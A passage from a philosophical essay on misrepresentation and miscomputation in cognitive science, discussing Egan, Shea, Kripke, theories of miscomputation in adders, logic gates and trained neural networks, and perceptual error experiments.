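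Nicholas Shea tries to get a more definite answer from causes. In his 2018 book he ties content to task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning, has stabilized. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a 2019 set of replies to reviewers of that book, summarizes the rest of the account. An internal state R carries information about a condition C when

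P(C | R) > P(C),

that is, when C is more probable given that R has occurred. This is a weak requirement. The frog's state makes a fly more probable, and also food and a small dark moving thing. Shea therefore adds that the content must be a condition that helps to explain, without any intermediate step, how the system performs its task functions. (He also allows structural correspondences, such as the correspondence between a map and a territory, to play this role.)

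Shea applies the test to the frog. The frog shoots its tongue at a place where there is a fly and eats it, and the frog's survival stabilizes the whole pattern of behaviour. The presence of a fly is one of the causes of that survival, but the fly's blackness is not. We could mention a little black thing when explaining why the frog survived, but only if we added that most little black things in the pond are flies. He compares this to an object on a set of scales, where the object's mass tips the scales even though its volume may correlate with its mass.

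By this test, the frog's response to the pellet is an error no matter who is explaining it. The wax-filled fly is harder to classify, because Shea grants that it may be unclear whether the cause is the biological category *fly* or the ecological category *flying nutritious object*, and the verdict in the last column of the table depends on which it is. His comparison with the scales seems to favour the second. An edible beetle would have fed the frog and a wax-filled fly would not, so being a fly looks like another property that merely correlates with the cause. Shea also warns that real frogs probably use such an early visual signal for several purposes, which would favour a content like *little black thing* after all.

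In her review of the book, as Shea reports it, Egan argued that this account has its own pragmatic element. She said that too many objective causal relations connect an internal state with the world, and that preferring the unmediated ones reflects what we find explanatory. Shea answers with the example of a rat that has learned to set off in a certain direction from location L in a maze to reach food. When the rat is at L, a particular cell in its brain fires. The firing correlates with being at L, with being near a black dot on the floor there, and with seeing certain landmarks at certain angles. Only being at L makes the rat's direction the right one. If someone moved the dot to another corner of the maze, setting off in that direction from the dot would not lead to the food.

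Shea concludes that causal facts fix the content, although the resulting explanations happen to be easier to follow. He notes that longer texts are usually harder to explain, but a text's length depends only on how many words it has. If causal relations in biology depended on observers, content would be no more observer-dependent than the properties that other sciences study.

Some internal states correlate with nothing that directly stabilizes behaviour. Shea describes an animal that learns to reach for a moving object. It works out the object's direction from states that correlate with surface colour and small local movements. The reward depends on the direction, not the colour. Shea assigns contents to the earlier states by looking for conditions that together make the direction more probable, in a way that parallels how the states together cause the final state. This rules out many candidate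 contents, because the contents have to fit one another as well as the world.

I think a careful defender of Egan should give up the charge that "unmediated" just means easy to follow and press a different one.

 

The frog snaps because the fly is small, dark and moving, and it survives because the fly is nutritious. Both are causal relations, and Shea ties content to the second. He does so because he thinks that stabilized outcomes, robust behaviour and internal processing cluster together in nature, and that misrepresentation explains the failures that follow from it. Egan could accept all these causal facts and still say that a scientist studying the frog's retina needs the first relation more than the second. They would then disagree about whether one relation deserves the name "content" more than the others, and the example of the rat in the maze does not settle that.

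In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Robert Cummins proposes a different structure for error. He distinguishes what a representation fits from its target, which is what the system is supposed to represent on a given occasion. The system makes an error when it applies a representation to a target that the representation does not fit. A visitor who uses an accurate map of Paris in Lyon goes wrong because she applies the map to the wrong city.

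The displaced desert ant suits this account well. Its home vector of 30 m west and 40 m south fits the journey from the food to the nest. After the experimenter carries the ant 25 m east, the journey home is 55 m west and 40 m south, but the ant still applies the old vector, which does not fit this new target. The frog suits the account less well. The target is presumably whatever is now in front of the frog, and if the frog's state fits only flies, applying it to a pellet is an error. But Cummins explains what a representation fits by its structure, and a state that merely switches on or off has very little structure. Egan adds that even a richly structured state will resemble many different things. Cummins also relies on the function of the mechanism to fix the target, so for the frog he would face the question that divides Millikan and Neander.

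### What the causal facts rule out

Orlandi finds the argument from indeterminacy unpersuasive, as does William Ramsey in a 2020 paper that Orlandi cites. Orlandi points out that some attributions of content are plainly worse than others.

Egan agrees that some interpretations are worse than others. In her 2020 chapter, she considers someone who interprets a system's states as representing the Dow Jones share index. This interpretation would be justified only if the states followed the index, and barring a miracle, they could do that only if they were causally connected to share prices. She also requires that the system use the states in a way that serves the ability being explained. The frog's state therefore cannot represent share prices, and since the frog does not use it to escape from anything, it cannot represent herons either. That leaves a few conditions that normally occur together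 in a pond.

The table could have a fourth column, in which an experimenter puts the frog in a dark, empty tank and triggers the state with an electrode. The tank contains no fly, food or small dark moving thing, so the state is an error under all three contents. A snap at an edible fly is accurate under all three. The verdict depends on the explainer's choice only when a case meets some of the candidate conditions but not others, as with the pellet and the wax-filled fly. Such cases are unusual, and frog researchers often create them on purpose.

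That supports Orlandi up to a point, since many errors would survive any reasonable change of interests. But Egan's claim goes further. She thinks the state could have had no content at all, in which case the electrode would only have caused a tongue to move. A realist has to explain why the state is false when there is no fly. A missing correlation is not enough, because smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything. The usual answer is biological function, and the electrode is an easier case for that answer than the pellet, because Millikan and Neander would both count the electrode case as an error.

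A reader raised a related objection in the comments on the Brains Blog's *Symposium* on Egan's book. He argued that whether an attribution of content is true has nothing to do with why someone makes it. For example, fire investigators name the dropped match and not the oxygen as the cause of a fire because they can do something about the match, but their interests do not make it a cause. Perhaps interests likewise only select which of the frog's correlations we mention. Egan replied that the objection denied her view without arguing against it. She also said that mental states might have had different contents if the practical considerations had been different. The comparison with the fire works against her only if the frog's state has some content regardless of our interests, which is what she and the realists dispute.

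### Cheap errors and the interpreters' own mistakes

Creating an error might seem too easy if it takes only a gloss. A Venus flytrap sometimes closes on something that is not an insect, and someone could gloss the closing as representing an insect and conclude that the plant had made a mistake. Egan answers that her account has no implications for flytraps because it concerns only what representations do in explanations of cognitive abilities. This answer excludes plants, but it relies on our already knowing which abilities are cognitive. Her requirement about use is more helpful with a tree that fails to add a ring in a bad year. The rings correlate with the tree's age, but the tree does not use them to do anything that depends on knowing its age.

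Theorists can also get rid of an error too easily. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone takes a shower, its manufacturer could describe it as a detector of smoke or steam, and under that description it would be working perfectly. For Egan, theorists start with the ability they want to explain, and that ability restricts the contents they may assign. People bought the alarm to warn them of fires, and the new description does not make it any better at that. The frog has no buyers whose purpose sets the standard, so the theorist who chooses which ability to explain also chooses the standard. Egan's safeguard is that theorists usually set out to explain abilities we already recognized, such as seeing what is where. This keeps them from inventing a standard to suit the mechanism, but theorists in two established sciences could still judge the same frog by different standards.

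Interpreters also make mistakes. A biologist might watch the frog swallow a pellet and mistakenly report that it caught a fly. If every misrepresentation depends on a gloss, then hers depends on someone else's gloss of her, that person's mistakes depend on a further gloss, and so on. Egan cannot easily stop this regress by giving human thoughts more substantial content, because her 2025 book extends the deflationary account to beliefs.

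Egan can say that the regress does not damage the explanation, because the theory proper of the frog's behaviour mentions no interpreters, and neither would a theory proper of the biologist's. She makes a similar move when she considers whether appealing to interests, which are themselves mental states, makes her account unscientific. She answers that the interests affect only the gloss. This seems right as far as explaining behaviour goes. But a gloss can be good or bad. Egan wants to say that interpreting a frog as representing share prices is unjustified, and that judgement must be more than a report of another interpreter's preference.

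Chirimuuta's *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, a comment on the 2025 book, suggests where the regress might end. She draws on Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the space of causes, where scientific explanations belong, and the space of reasons, where people justify what they say. She argues that science leaves meaning out from the start, so its failure to find any doesn't show that meaning is less real than causes. If she is right, the biologist's report can be wrong by the standards people hold each other to when they give and ask for reasons, and no further interpreter is needed. The frog takes no part in that practice, so its errors could still be part of a gloss. Egan would have to accept that the gloss draws on something that is not itself a gloss. Dennett would instead end the regress with natural selection, which produces creatures with purposes without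 having any itself.

### Chomsky's science without error

Chomsky would leave the frog table blank. In a 1995 passage that Egan quotes, he writes that there is "no meaningful question" about the content of a frog's supposed representation of a fly or a moving dot. He says the same about a person who sees a rotating cube in an experiment. A real cube, a series of flashed images, some other stimulation of the retina, or her own imagination might have caused her internal structure. The theory classifies the structure by its role in processing, which is the same in every case. If flashed images were the cause, we would normally say that they fooled her, but Chomsky assigns that remark to what he calls ethnoscience, our culture's everyday way of understanding things.

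Egan thinks this makes his use of the word "representation" too broad, because intelligent systems have many kinds of internal states that play a role in processing, and surely not all of them are representations. Her main objection is still that the theories are meant to explain abilities, which people and animals exercise well or badly. A complete description of the frog's neurons and tongue muscles would not mention catching prey. Someone has to connect the description with the catching, and Egan thinks they use the gloss to do this.

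Egan and Chomsky are close on the theory proper. In a passage of the 2025 book that Chirimuuta quotes, Egan concedes that there is "a sense in which eliminativists such as Stich and Chomsky are right", since representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic explanation of our abilities. They disagree about whether a notion that reflects our interests has a place in science. In a note to the 2014 paper, Egan points out that biology also rests on such interests. To someone who looked only at fundamental physics, the line between living and lifeless things would seem just as arbitrary as the line between reasoning well and getting something wrong. The comparison is a good answer to Chomsky, but it does not fit the frog exactly, because an ecologist and a neuroscientist who agree that the frog is alive may still give different answers about whether it makes an error with the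 pellet.

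## Errors in the computation itself

The frog that snaps at a pellet, the walker at dusk and the tourist in the Ames room all have working visual systems. Egan also allows for errors in which the mechanism itself goes wrong. In a note to her 2014 paper, she writes that mathematical content can be false too, because a device that malfunctions "may misrepresent the output of the specified function". For example, if someone enters 2 and 3 into an adding machine with a loose wire, it might go into the state that maps to 6. This would be a miscomputation wherever the machine was.

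Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), returns to the theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the brain miscalculates the difference, the hand misses. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024), quotes her remark that such a miscalculation is "a perfectly good explanation of motor control failure". He adds that it explains a pattern of failures, not just one. If a cup is 50 cm away and the brain calculates 60 cm, the hand goes 10 cm too far. A larger result would take it farther past the cup, and a result below 50 cm would leave it short.

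But a miscomputation does not always make the task fail. In Shadmehr and Wise's theory, the brain keeps monitoring the hand and the target and tries to reduce the difference between them to zero. Suppose someone reaches for a cup 50 cm away in a series of separate movements, and her brain always calculates the vector 20% too long. Her hand first goes 60 cm and ends up 10 cm past the cup. It then moves back 12 cm, which leaves it 2 cm short. The next movement, of 2.4 cm, takes it to within half a centimetre of the cup, and she gets the cup even though every subtraction was wrong.

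### When two faults cancel

A computation can be right or wrong in a normal or an abnormal environment, which gives four combinations. For example, the desert ant that found food 30 m east and 40 m north of its nest should compute a home vector of (−30, −40), but a fault in its path integration could produce (−55, −40) instead. The table shows where the ant finishes in each case.

| | Normal: nobody moves the ant | Abnormal: an experimenter moves it 25 m east |
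|---|---|---|
| **Right vector** (−30, −40) | at the nest | 25 m east of the nest |
| **Wrong vector** (−55, −40) | 25 m west of the nest | at the nest |

The ant at the top right is a case of mismatch, and the ant at the bottom left has miscomputed. Both miss by 25 m, so a biologist could not tell the cause from the size of the miss. The biologist could find the cause by leaving both ants alone on their next trip, when only an ant with a lasting fault would miss again.

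The ant at the bottom right gets home because the experimenter happened to move it by exactly the amount that cancelled the error in its vector. If the home vector represents where the nest is, this ant's vector is accurate when it sets off, even though it is wrong as a sum of the steps the ant walked. The walker at dusk had the opposite problem. Her visual system did the mathematics correctly but, under the usual gloss, represented a step that was not there.

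The table assumes that (−30, −40) is the right answer, which is true if the ant is supposed to add up its steps. But if an ant's vectors always pointed 25 m too far west, someone could describe it as flawlessly computing a different function, which adds up the steps and then adds 25 m to the west.

### Nine plus nine

An electronic adder that holds four binary digits raises the same problem in a simpler form. Four digits can express the numbers from 0 to 15, and 9 is 1001. To add 9 and 9, the adder starts with the rightmost column, where 1 + 1 gives 0 with 1 to carry. The second column is then 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the third is 0 + 0 = 0. In the fourth, 1 + 1 again gives 0 with 1 to carry, but there is no fifth column to carry it to. The output is 0010, or 2.

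Given 9 and 9, the adder outputs 2. This is a mistake if the adder is computing ordinary addition, since the sum is 18, but it is correct for addition modulo 16, which subtracts 16 from any total above 15. The adder accepts 256 pairs of numbers. The two functions agree on the 136 pairs whose total is at most 15, and for the other 120 the adder always gives the answer for addition modulo 16. We can therefore describe it as a device that adds but gets nearly half the pairs wrong, or as one that adds modulo 16 and makes no mistakes.

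Saul Kripke made a problem of this kind famous in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He invented a function called quus, which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both functions. When she now says that 68 + 57 is 125, a sceptic asks what in everything she has said and done so far makes that the right answer. Her disposition to say 125 does not settle the question, because people are also disposed to make certain mistakes, and a disposition determines what someone will say, not what she ought to say. Kripke thought that machines face the same difficulty. When a gear slips, we call the result a malfunction because of what the designer intended, not because of anything in the machine's own behaviour.

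Kripke's sceptical problem arises partly because there are only a limited number of past answers. The adder has no untested cases, but someone who works through all 256 input pairs will still not know whether the answer 2 is a mistake.

Egan observes in a note that addition is defined for infinitely many numbers, so any claim that a physical device adds involves some idealization. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she also accepts that computational descriptions idealize, but rejects the view that they are therefore not literally true. However, we can idealize the adder in two ways. It adds if we ignore its lack of a fifth column, but it adds modulo 16 if we ignore only the possibility of a broken wire.

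On Egan's account, the choice of function presumably depends on the ability being explained. If the adder is part of a shop's till, the relevant function is addition, and an output of 2 for 9 + 9 undercharges the customer by 16. If it tracks a pointer on a dial with marks numbered 0 to 15, 2 is correct, because moving nine marks on from 9 brings the pointer to 2. So the ability being explained sets the standard for the computation as well as for perception.

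### Accounts of miscomputation

Most philosophers who have written about miscomputation place the standard for correct computation outside the device. Their accounts are easier to compare with a second example, an adder in which the wire carrying a 1 out of the rightmost column has broken. This adder loses 2 whenever both numbers are odd. For 9 + 9 it gives 0, which is wrong both for addition and for addition modulo 16.

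Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computer is a mechanism with the function of transforming digits according to a rule. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump, so on this view a computer can miscompute. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, lists five standards by which Piccinini thinks we can judge a computer: its designer's intentions, the blueprint, what the manufacturer built, the program and how someone uses it. The sound adder meets the blueprint for a four-bit adder. If its designer wanted it to handle every sum a shop might need, it falls short of her intentions. If she didn't, the shopkeeper who enters 9 and 9 is using it incorrectly. The damaged adder no longer works even as the manufacturer built it.

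These standards put very different things under one name. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify malfunction as only one type of miscomputation. Following Alan Turing, they separate errors of functioning from errors of design. The broken wire causes an error of functioning. If someone installs the working adder in a till, its answer of 2 is an error of design, and whoever chose the adder is responsible.

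Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, objects to treating every malfunction as a miscomputation. An adder with a dead battery gives no output, and a device that is not computing cannot be computing wrongly. A theory of miscomputation must therefore specify what the faulty device is computing as well as what it should compute. On Tucker's account, a device miscomputes when these two differ. Its present internal organization determines what it computes, while what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system.

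By this standard, the damaged adder computes a definite function, one that drops 2 from the sum of two odd numbers, but nobody wanted that function. The sound adder computes addition modulo 16, and whether it miscomputes depends on whether it is in the till or behind the dial. Tucker allows that if two people intend one device for different purposes, it can miscompute relative to one person's intentions but not the other's. He also accepts the odd consequence that the solar system may be computing something, since a device needs no purpose to compute. It cannot miscompute, though, because there is nothing it should compute.

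Dewhurst agrees with much of this but denies that anything ever miscomputes. His example is a component that adds two input voltages and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose each input is either 0 or 5 volts and the threshold is 7 volts. The component then switches on only if both inputs are 5, so it computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 3 volts, one input is enough, and it computes OR. The component has malfunctioned physically, but Dewhurst argues that it correctly follows the rule set by its new structure. He would treat the damaged adder the same way. The sound adder, on his view, has done what its structure makes it do, and any fault lies with whoever expected 18.

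The disagreement here is smaller than Dewhurst's title suggests. He accepts that a device's behaviour can differ from what its designer wanted, and he does not mind calling this miscomputation informally. He suspects that Tucker might agree to reserve the word "computation" for what a device actually does.

Dewhurst's argument is weaker for a fault that lasts only a moment. Suppose a spark makes a sound adder give 7 for 2 + 3 once, and it gives 5 every time afterwards. Dewhurst could say that the adder's structure changed for an instant and that it correctly followed the rule of that instant. But we could invent such a rule for any output, and it would explain nothing about the adder. Tucker does not deal with this case, because he assumes for simplicity that a device always behaves as its organization disposes it to. Egan's distinction between competence, which is what a system can do in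 principle, and performance on a given occasion fits the case better. We can infer the adder's usual function from its behaviour before and after the spark, and that function gives 5 for 2 and 3, not 7.

A permanent fault is harder for Egan to count as an error, because the device's usual behaviour then includes the fault. She could appeal to success in the normal environment. Vector addition explains how ants in general get home, and a function that adds an extra 25 m does not, so an ant that computes the second function is in error by that standard. The standard doesn't require a designer, but it still depends on which ability we choose to explain, as it did for the till and the dial.

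Dewhurst's proposal for psychiatry is close to Egan's idea of mismatch. Some researchers explain mental disorders as miscomputations in the brain. Dewhurst suggests that in many of these supposed miscomputations the brain is working properly, but in an environment it did not develop for. He draws on Justin Garson's example of a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home. The aggression later does harm in a safer environment, where the child is diagnosed with conduct disorder.

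### The same gate as AND and as OR

So far we have taken for granted which numbers or truth values a device's states stand for. Shagrir questions this with a simple logic gate. In this gate, voltages from 5 to 10 count as high and those below 5 as low, and the output is high unless both inputs are low. The last two columns of the table translate each row into true (T) and false (F), first with high as true and then with low as true.

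| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true | If low is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |
| high | low | high | T, F → T | F, T → F |
| low | high | high | F, T → T | T, F → F |
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |

The fourth column is the function OR, which is true if at least one input is true. The fifth is AND, which is true only if both are. The gate's physical behaviour is the same in both columns, a situation philosophers call computational indeterminacy.

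Egan criticizes other theories for leaving cognitive content indeterminate, but Facchin argues that the same problem undermines her own account of mathematical content. An adder whose inputs are limited to the numbers from 1 to 9 could equally well be operating on presidents of the United States. When it takes the states for 7 and 9 to the state for 16, we can read this as taking Andrew Jackson and William Henry Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, to Abraham Lincoln, the sixteenth. Looking at the larger machine does not remove the indeterminacy. If we connect an AND gate to a gate that reverses its output, the pair computes "not both", but if we swap true and false throughout, the same pair computes "neither". Facchin says that we can always repeat the swap, however much machinery we add.

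He concludes that mathematical content cannot misrepresent, since misrepresentation requires a determinate content. This seems too strong for relabelling of this kind. Suppose the adder breaks and goes from the states for 7 and 9 to the state for 18. Under the other reading, it has gone from Jackson and Harrison to Ulysses Grant, the eighteenth president, when it should have reached Lincoln. Similarly, if Shagrir's gate gives a low output when one input is high and the other low, it has output false instead of true as an OR gate, and true instead of false as an AND gate. Changing the labels changes what the error is about, but the device has gone into the wrong state either way. In the frog's case, by contrast, changing the content of its state from *frog food* to *small dark moving thing* turned an error into a success.

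Identifying these errors requires agreement on what the device does when it works properly, including which physical differences matter. Tucker discusses an older example of Shagrir's, a component that responds differently to voltages up to 2.5 volts, from 2.5 to 5, and above 5. Suppose it should receive 1 volt but receives 4. If each range counts as a separate digit, the component has received the wrong one. But if digits are grouped by what the whole machine distinguishes, and it separates only voltages above 5 from the rest, then 1 and 4 volts are the same digit and there is no error. Piccinini groups digits by the larger machine. Tucker would count three digits, because he thinks a part can work with more digits than the whole. Whether there is an error can therefore depend on how voltages are grouped into digits, though not on how those digits are labelled.

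### Whether the world settles the function

Shagrir reports that Egan, in her 2025 book, dismisses strange readings such as Facchin's because they explain nothing. For Egan, mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organization behind an ability, and interpreting the system's states as presidents does not help do that. Shagrir replies that the AND and OR readings are harder to dismiss, because either can be the useful one.

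Shagrir imagines connecting his gate to a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. In one arm, a sensor sends a high voltage when something presses on it, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. OR explains this behaviour. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides, which AND explains. The gate is the same in both arms, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir proposes that this is what the voltages represent in the world, since a high voltage means pressure in the first arm and a low voltage means pressure in the second.

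If he is right, the function in the theory proper depends on cognitive content, which Egan assigns to the gloss. The gloss would then also determine what a miscomputation gets wrong, though not whether one has occurred. For example, if only one side is under pressure, a low output from the gate is wrong in both arms. It falsely signals no pressure in the first arm and pressure on both sides in the second.

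Egan argues in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* on The Brains Blog that the facts that distinguish the two arms are causal, and that none of them concerns what represents what. Once we have specified how the gate behaves under different voltages, she says, there is "nothing indeterminate" left for content to settle. Those causal facts may support a gloss about pressure, but the gloss does not explain why the arm moves.

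Egan is right that the wiring is enough to predict every movement of either arm. But the gate in each arm receives both high and low voltages, one for pressure and one for its absence, while she writes as if it received only high voltages in one arm and only low voltages in the other. The arms differ in how the sensors and the motor are connected to the gate. Egan can restate her answer in those terms, since an electrician could describe the connections without mentioning content.

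Even so, the wiring does not require us to label pressure as true. We could label its absence as true and describe the first arm as staying still only when both sides are free of pressure, which is an AND. Egan could reply that the two descriptions are equivalent and that the explanation does not depend on which we choose. This seems correct, but it supports part of Shagrir's argument. He points out that if a theory does not distinguish OR from AND, mathematical content also looks like a gloss. Tucker readily accepts this. On his view, the organization of the gate determines neither the 0s and 1s nor the logical function, and he calls this "a feature, not a bug". Egan would find it harder to accept, because she says that mathematical content is essential to a computational mechanism.

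External facts may be able to determine which function a system computes without any appeal to content. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025), in *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*, propose a strategy that, unlike the semantic approach, does not require representational properties. It distinguishes narrow from wide individuation, and Shagrir classes it with accounts that appeal to environmental facts. For the robot arm, the relevant fact might be that its maker needs it to respond to pressure on either side. Egan already uses facts about the environment to explain success, so she could accept this more easily than Shagrir's proposal. But such a fact would help determine which function the arm computes, and she describes that function as independent of the environment.

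### Finding the signal in a brain

An engineer knows which voltages in an adder matter, but a neuroscientist has to find out which features of a neuron's activity matter. Mace and Roskies argue that this makes vehicles indeterminate as well. Researchers who revise a signal and its content together may start with single cells and end with whole populations or circuits. Mace and Roskies therefore expect Egan's view to collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and content or a robust realism.

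The choice of vehicle also affects what counts as a miscomputation. Suppose a neuron normally responds to some stimulus by firing five times in a tenth of a second, always in the same rhythm, but today it fires five times in a different rhythm. This output is wrong if the timing of the spikes matters, but normal if only their number does.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts that researchers have to look for a variable, such as a feature of a stimulus, that correlates with neural activity, but she denies that this variable is the content. The variable is one of the objective facts that help determine content, and its relation to the vehicle, usually causal, belongs to the theory proper. A provisional content can guide the search for a vehicle without being an essential property of the vehicle researchers find.

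This is a good answer to an argument from how research proceeds. In the neuron example, we can ask whether the cells that receive its signals respond differently to the two rhythms. This is a causal question, even if nobody would have thought to ask it without first guessing what the neuron represents. If the cells do not respond differently, the change makes no difference to the rest of the computation. The question may still lack a clear answer in a real brain, where some receiving cells could respond to the number of spikes and others to their timing.

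### The function a trained network computes

An artificial neural network removes much of this uncertainty, because its developers can inspect every number in it. The network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, combines the results and passes a value on. Training adjusts the weights, along with other stored numbers such as thresholds. Once training stops, these numbers and the arrangement of the units fix the network's output for every possible input. (Some systems choose at random among possible outputs, but the network still fixes the probabilities.)

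Such a network can give a wrong answer without any fault. Suppose the developers of a single unit want it to compute AND. The unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two weights of 1, and it outputs 1 if the weighted total is above a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 would give AND, but training stops too early and leaves it at 0.5. For the inputs 1 and 0, the total is 1, so the unit outputs 1 when the developers wanted 0. The unit did every multiplication, addition and comparison correctly, but with this threshold it computes OR.

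Hardware can also fail. If a damaged memory chip changes one of the weights from 1 to −1, the inputs 1 and 1 give a total of 0, and the unit outputs 0. That is wrong for both AND and OR. It also departs from the function the unit learned in training, so the unit miscomputes even if we ignore what the developers wanted. Dewhurst would say that the unit now correctly computes a third function.

Numerical faults raise the same problem as the adder. In a common 16-bit format for storing numbers, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. This result is correct under the format's rules, so anyone who says that a network has made a rounding error has already chosen ordinary arithmetic as the standard.

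In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish dysfunction, where an artefact does not do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, where it may do so but also has unwanted effects. They argue that software, considered as a type that many machines can run, may misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. A set of trained weights is similar, because the weights cannot break in the way a wire does, even if a chip running the network breaks.

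Ordinary software usually comes with a description of what it should do, but the developers of a trained network may have only a collection of examples. Kripke's problem then applies to what they intended. Suppose they train a network on the 136 sums that do not exceed 15, and it answers 2 to 9 + 9. The examples fit addition and addition modulo 16 equally well. The developers can say which they meant, but in other cases they may never have decided. If they trained a network to label pictures as dogs or cats, they may not have intended any answer for a fox. On Tucker's account, the network could not then miscompute by calling the fox a dog, unless something other than the developers' intentions set a standard.

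A wrong answer from an undamaged network is not always a mismatch either. On Egan's account, there is a mismatch only if computing the function is enough for the task in the normal environment. A network that recognizes pedestrians in daylight but misses them at night may meet this condition, if daylight is its normal environment. A badly trained network that misses them in daylight too does not meet it. Its failures are errors of design, because it computes the wrong function for the task in both settings.

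## Whether misrepresentation explains why a system fails

If we know only that a pedestrian detector computes the wrong function for its task, we know very little about any one of its failures. Suppose it makes a car brake for a long shadow. Its developers will probably say that it mistook the shadow for a person, which seems to explain why the car braked, and why it braked there and not at the next junction. If statements like this do explain failures, cognitive content belongs in the theory proper, and Egan is wrong to confine it to the gloss.

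In Shea's general version of the argument, misrepresentation explains "something going wrong in some way downstream", often in behaviour, and correct representation explains things going well. His example of a rat in a maze shows how much a single content can explain. Suppose the food is 3 m north of location L, and the cell that normally fires at L fires when the rat is 1 m east of L. The rat runs 3 m north and ends up 1 m east of the food. If the cell fires when the rat is 2 m west of L, the rat ends up 2 m west of the food. We can explain the whole pattern by saying that the firing represents the rat as being at L. The rat finds the food when this representation is correct, and when it is incorrect, the rat misses by exactly its distance from L.

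In her review of Shea's book, Egan objected that correlations can explain these failures without content. The firing normally occurs at L, and the run it starts leads to the food only from L, so the rat misses the food when the firing occurs elsewhere. Shea replies that robust correlations can sometimes explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not why reaching the food counts as a success and stopping a metre away does not. He attributes that difference to the rat's history, because it learned to make the run by getting food at the end of it.

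Egan could add this history to her list of facts without calling any of it content. But Shea thinks that content consists in facts of this kind, so a longer list doesn't show that content explains nothing. Similarly, explaining a boiling kettle by the motion of molecules doesn't show that heat had nothing to do with it. The comparison holds as long as one set of facts is the clear candidate for the content. Being at L is the clear candidate in the rat's case, but there are at least two good candidates in the case of the frog and the pellet, and whether there was an error for the content to explain depends on which one we choose.

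### A sphere made of light

Matthen draws a different argument from his example of an image that looks like a sphere but could be a lighting effect. A viewer who reaches for the apparent sphere cups her hands, and if she sees it on a slope, she expects it to roll. Matthen points out that she has learned that spheres roll, not that everything that looks like a sphere rolls, and that she can tell spheres from things that only look like them by touch. He concludes that she expects this thing to roll because she has taken it to be a sphere. The correlation between the look and real spheres explains why such expectations usually come true, but content is supposed to explain why she has the expectation at all, even when what she sees is only a lighting effect.

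In *Explaining representation*, Egan (2013) replied that she does not deny that perceptual experience is representational. She also grants cognitive content "several important explanatory functions", such as helping theorists keep track of the flow of information through a system, but she denies that content is essential to the mechanism. She traces much of the disagreement to the assumption, which she rejects, that if our conscious experiences have content essentially, the unconscious states that produce them must have it too. Computational theories, she writes, aim to explain how states come to be about things, so they should not start from states that are already about things.

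A deflationist can explain the cupped hands along these lines. One state in the viewer normally occurs when she sees a sphere, and another when she holds one. Both lead to a third state, which prepares her grip. The lighting effect sets off the first state, which leads to the third as usual, and she cups her hands. This explanation also predicts that she would cup her hands in response to any other image that set off the first state.

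Whether the theory explains her expectation is less clear. We can trace the causes of the state she is in, but calling that state an expectation that something will roll already describes it by its content. Egan would say that the theory explains how the viewer came to be in the state, and that the gloss identifies it as the expectation we were asking about. Matthen would reply that the gloss is then part of the explanation. So they disagree partly about whether identifying what needs to be explained is a step in explaining it.

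The philosopher Michael Rescorla makes a similar argument from perceptual illusions. People often see a faint pattern as moving more slowly than a bold one moving at the same speed. Bayesian models of vision explain this by combining a noisy measurement with a prior assumption that most things move slowly. In a simple version, the estimated speed is m × P/(P + N), where m is the measured speed, P is the variance of the prior, which is centered on zero, and N is the variance of the noise. If m is 10 and P is 36, a bold pattern with little noise (N = 4) gives an estimate of 9, and a faint one with more noise (N = 36) gives 5. Rescorla argues that such models explain illusions only if their outputs are estimates of something in the world, here speed. Facchin likewise points out in a footnote that miscomputing the square root of 75 doesn't explain why someone failed to grasp a cup unless the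 75 is, for example, an estimate of depth. Egan can answer that the output normally rises with the object's speed and controls how fast the eyes follow it, so a low output makes the eyes lag. This explains the lag, but as with the expectation, we need the gloss to say that the pattern looked slow.

### When brain activity follows the wrong answer

Neuroscientists can test whether brain activity matches the stimulus or a person's report by looking at error trials, where the two differ. In *Neuronal correlates of perception in early visual cortex* (2003), David Ress and David Heeger asked people in a brain scanner to detect a slight increase in the contrast of a pattern. The increase was present on some trials and absent on others. Early visual cortex was more active on hits and false alarms than on misses and correct rejections. It was more active when people reported an increase that was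 absent than when they missed one that was present, so on error trials its activity matched the report rather than the stimulus.

A deflationist can use noise to explain why a person answers yes on a false alarm, without giving the natural explanation that her visual cortex represented an increase that was not there. Suppose an increase adds 1 unit to the cortical response, random fluctuations raise or lower the response, and the person answers yes whenever the total is above 1. On a trial with no increase and a fluctuation of +1.4, the total is 1.4 and she answers yes. On a trial with an increase and a fluctuation of −0.6, the total is 0.4 and she answers no. The response is larger on the false alarm than on the miss, as Ress and Heeger found.

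This account explains the pattern rather than redescribing it, because it predicts how often each kind of error should occur if we strengthen the increase or reward people for saying yes. It doesn't refer to content, but it does refer to the task, because neither answer would be wrong without the experimenters' question. The experiment also doesn't show whether the extra activity caused the person to answer yes, or whether her attention or developing decision raised the activity. A realist who wants misrepresentation in the cortex to explain the false alarm needs the activity to have caused the answer.

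Error trials are still better evidence than much of what researchers get by decoding brain activity, which means working out from recordings what a subject saw or did. An experimenter may be able to decode something that the rest of the brain cannot. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk 2025) cites a study by Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that only some of the information they could decode was statistically related to what people did next.

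### Two kinds of face cell

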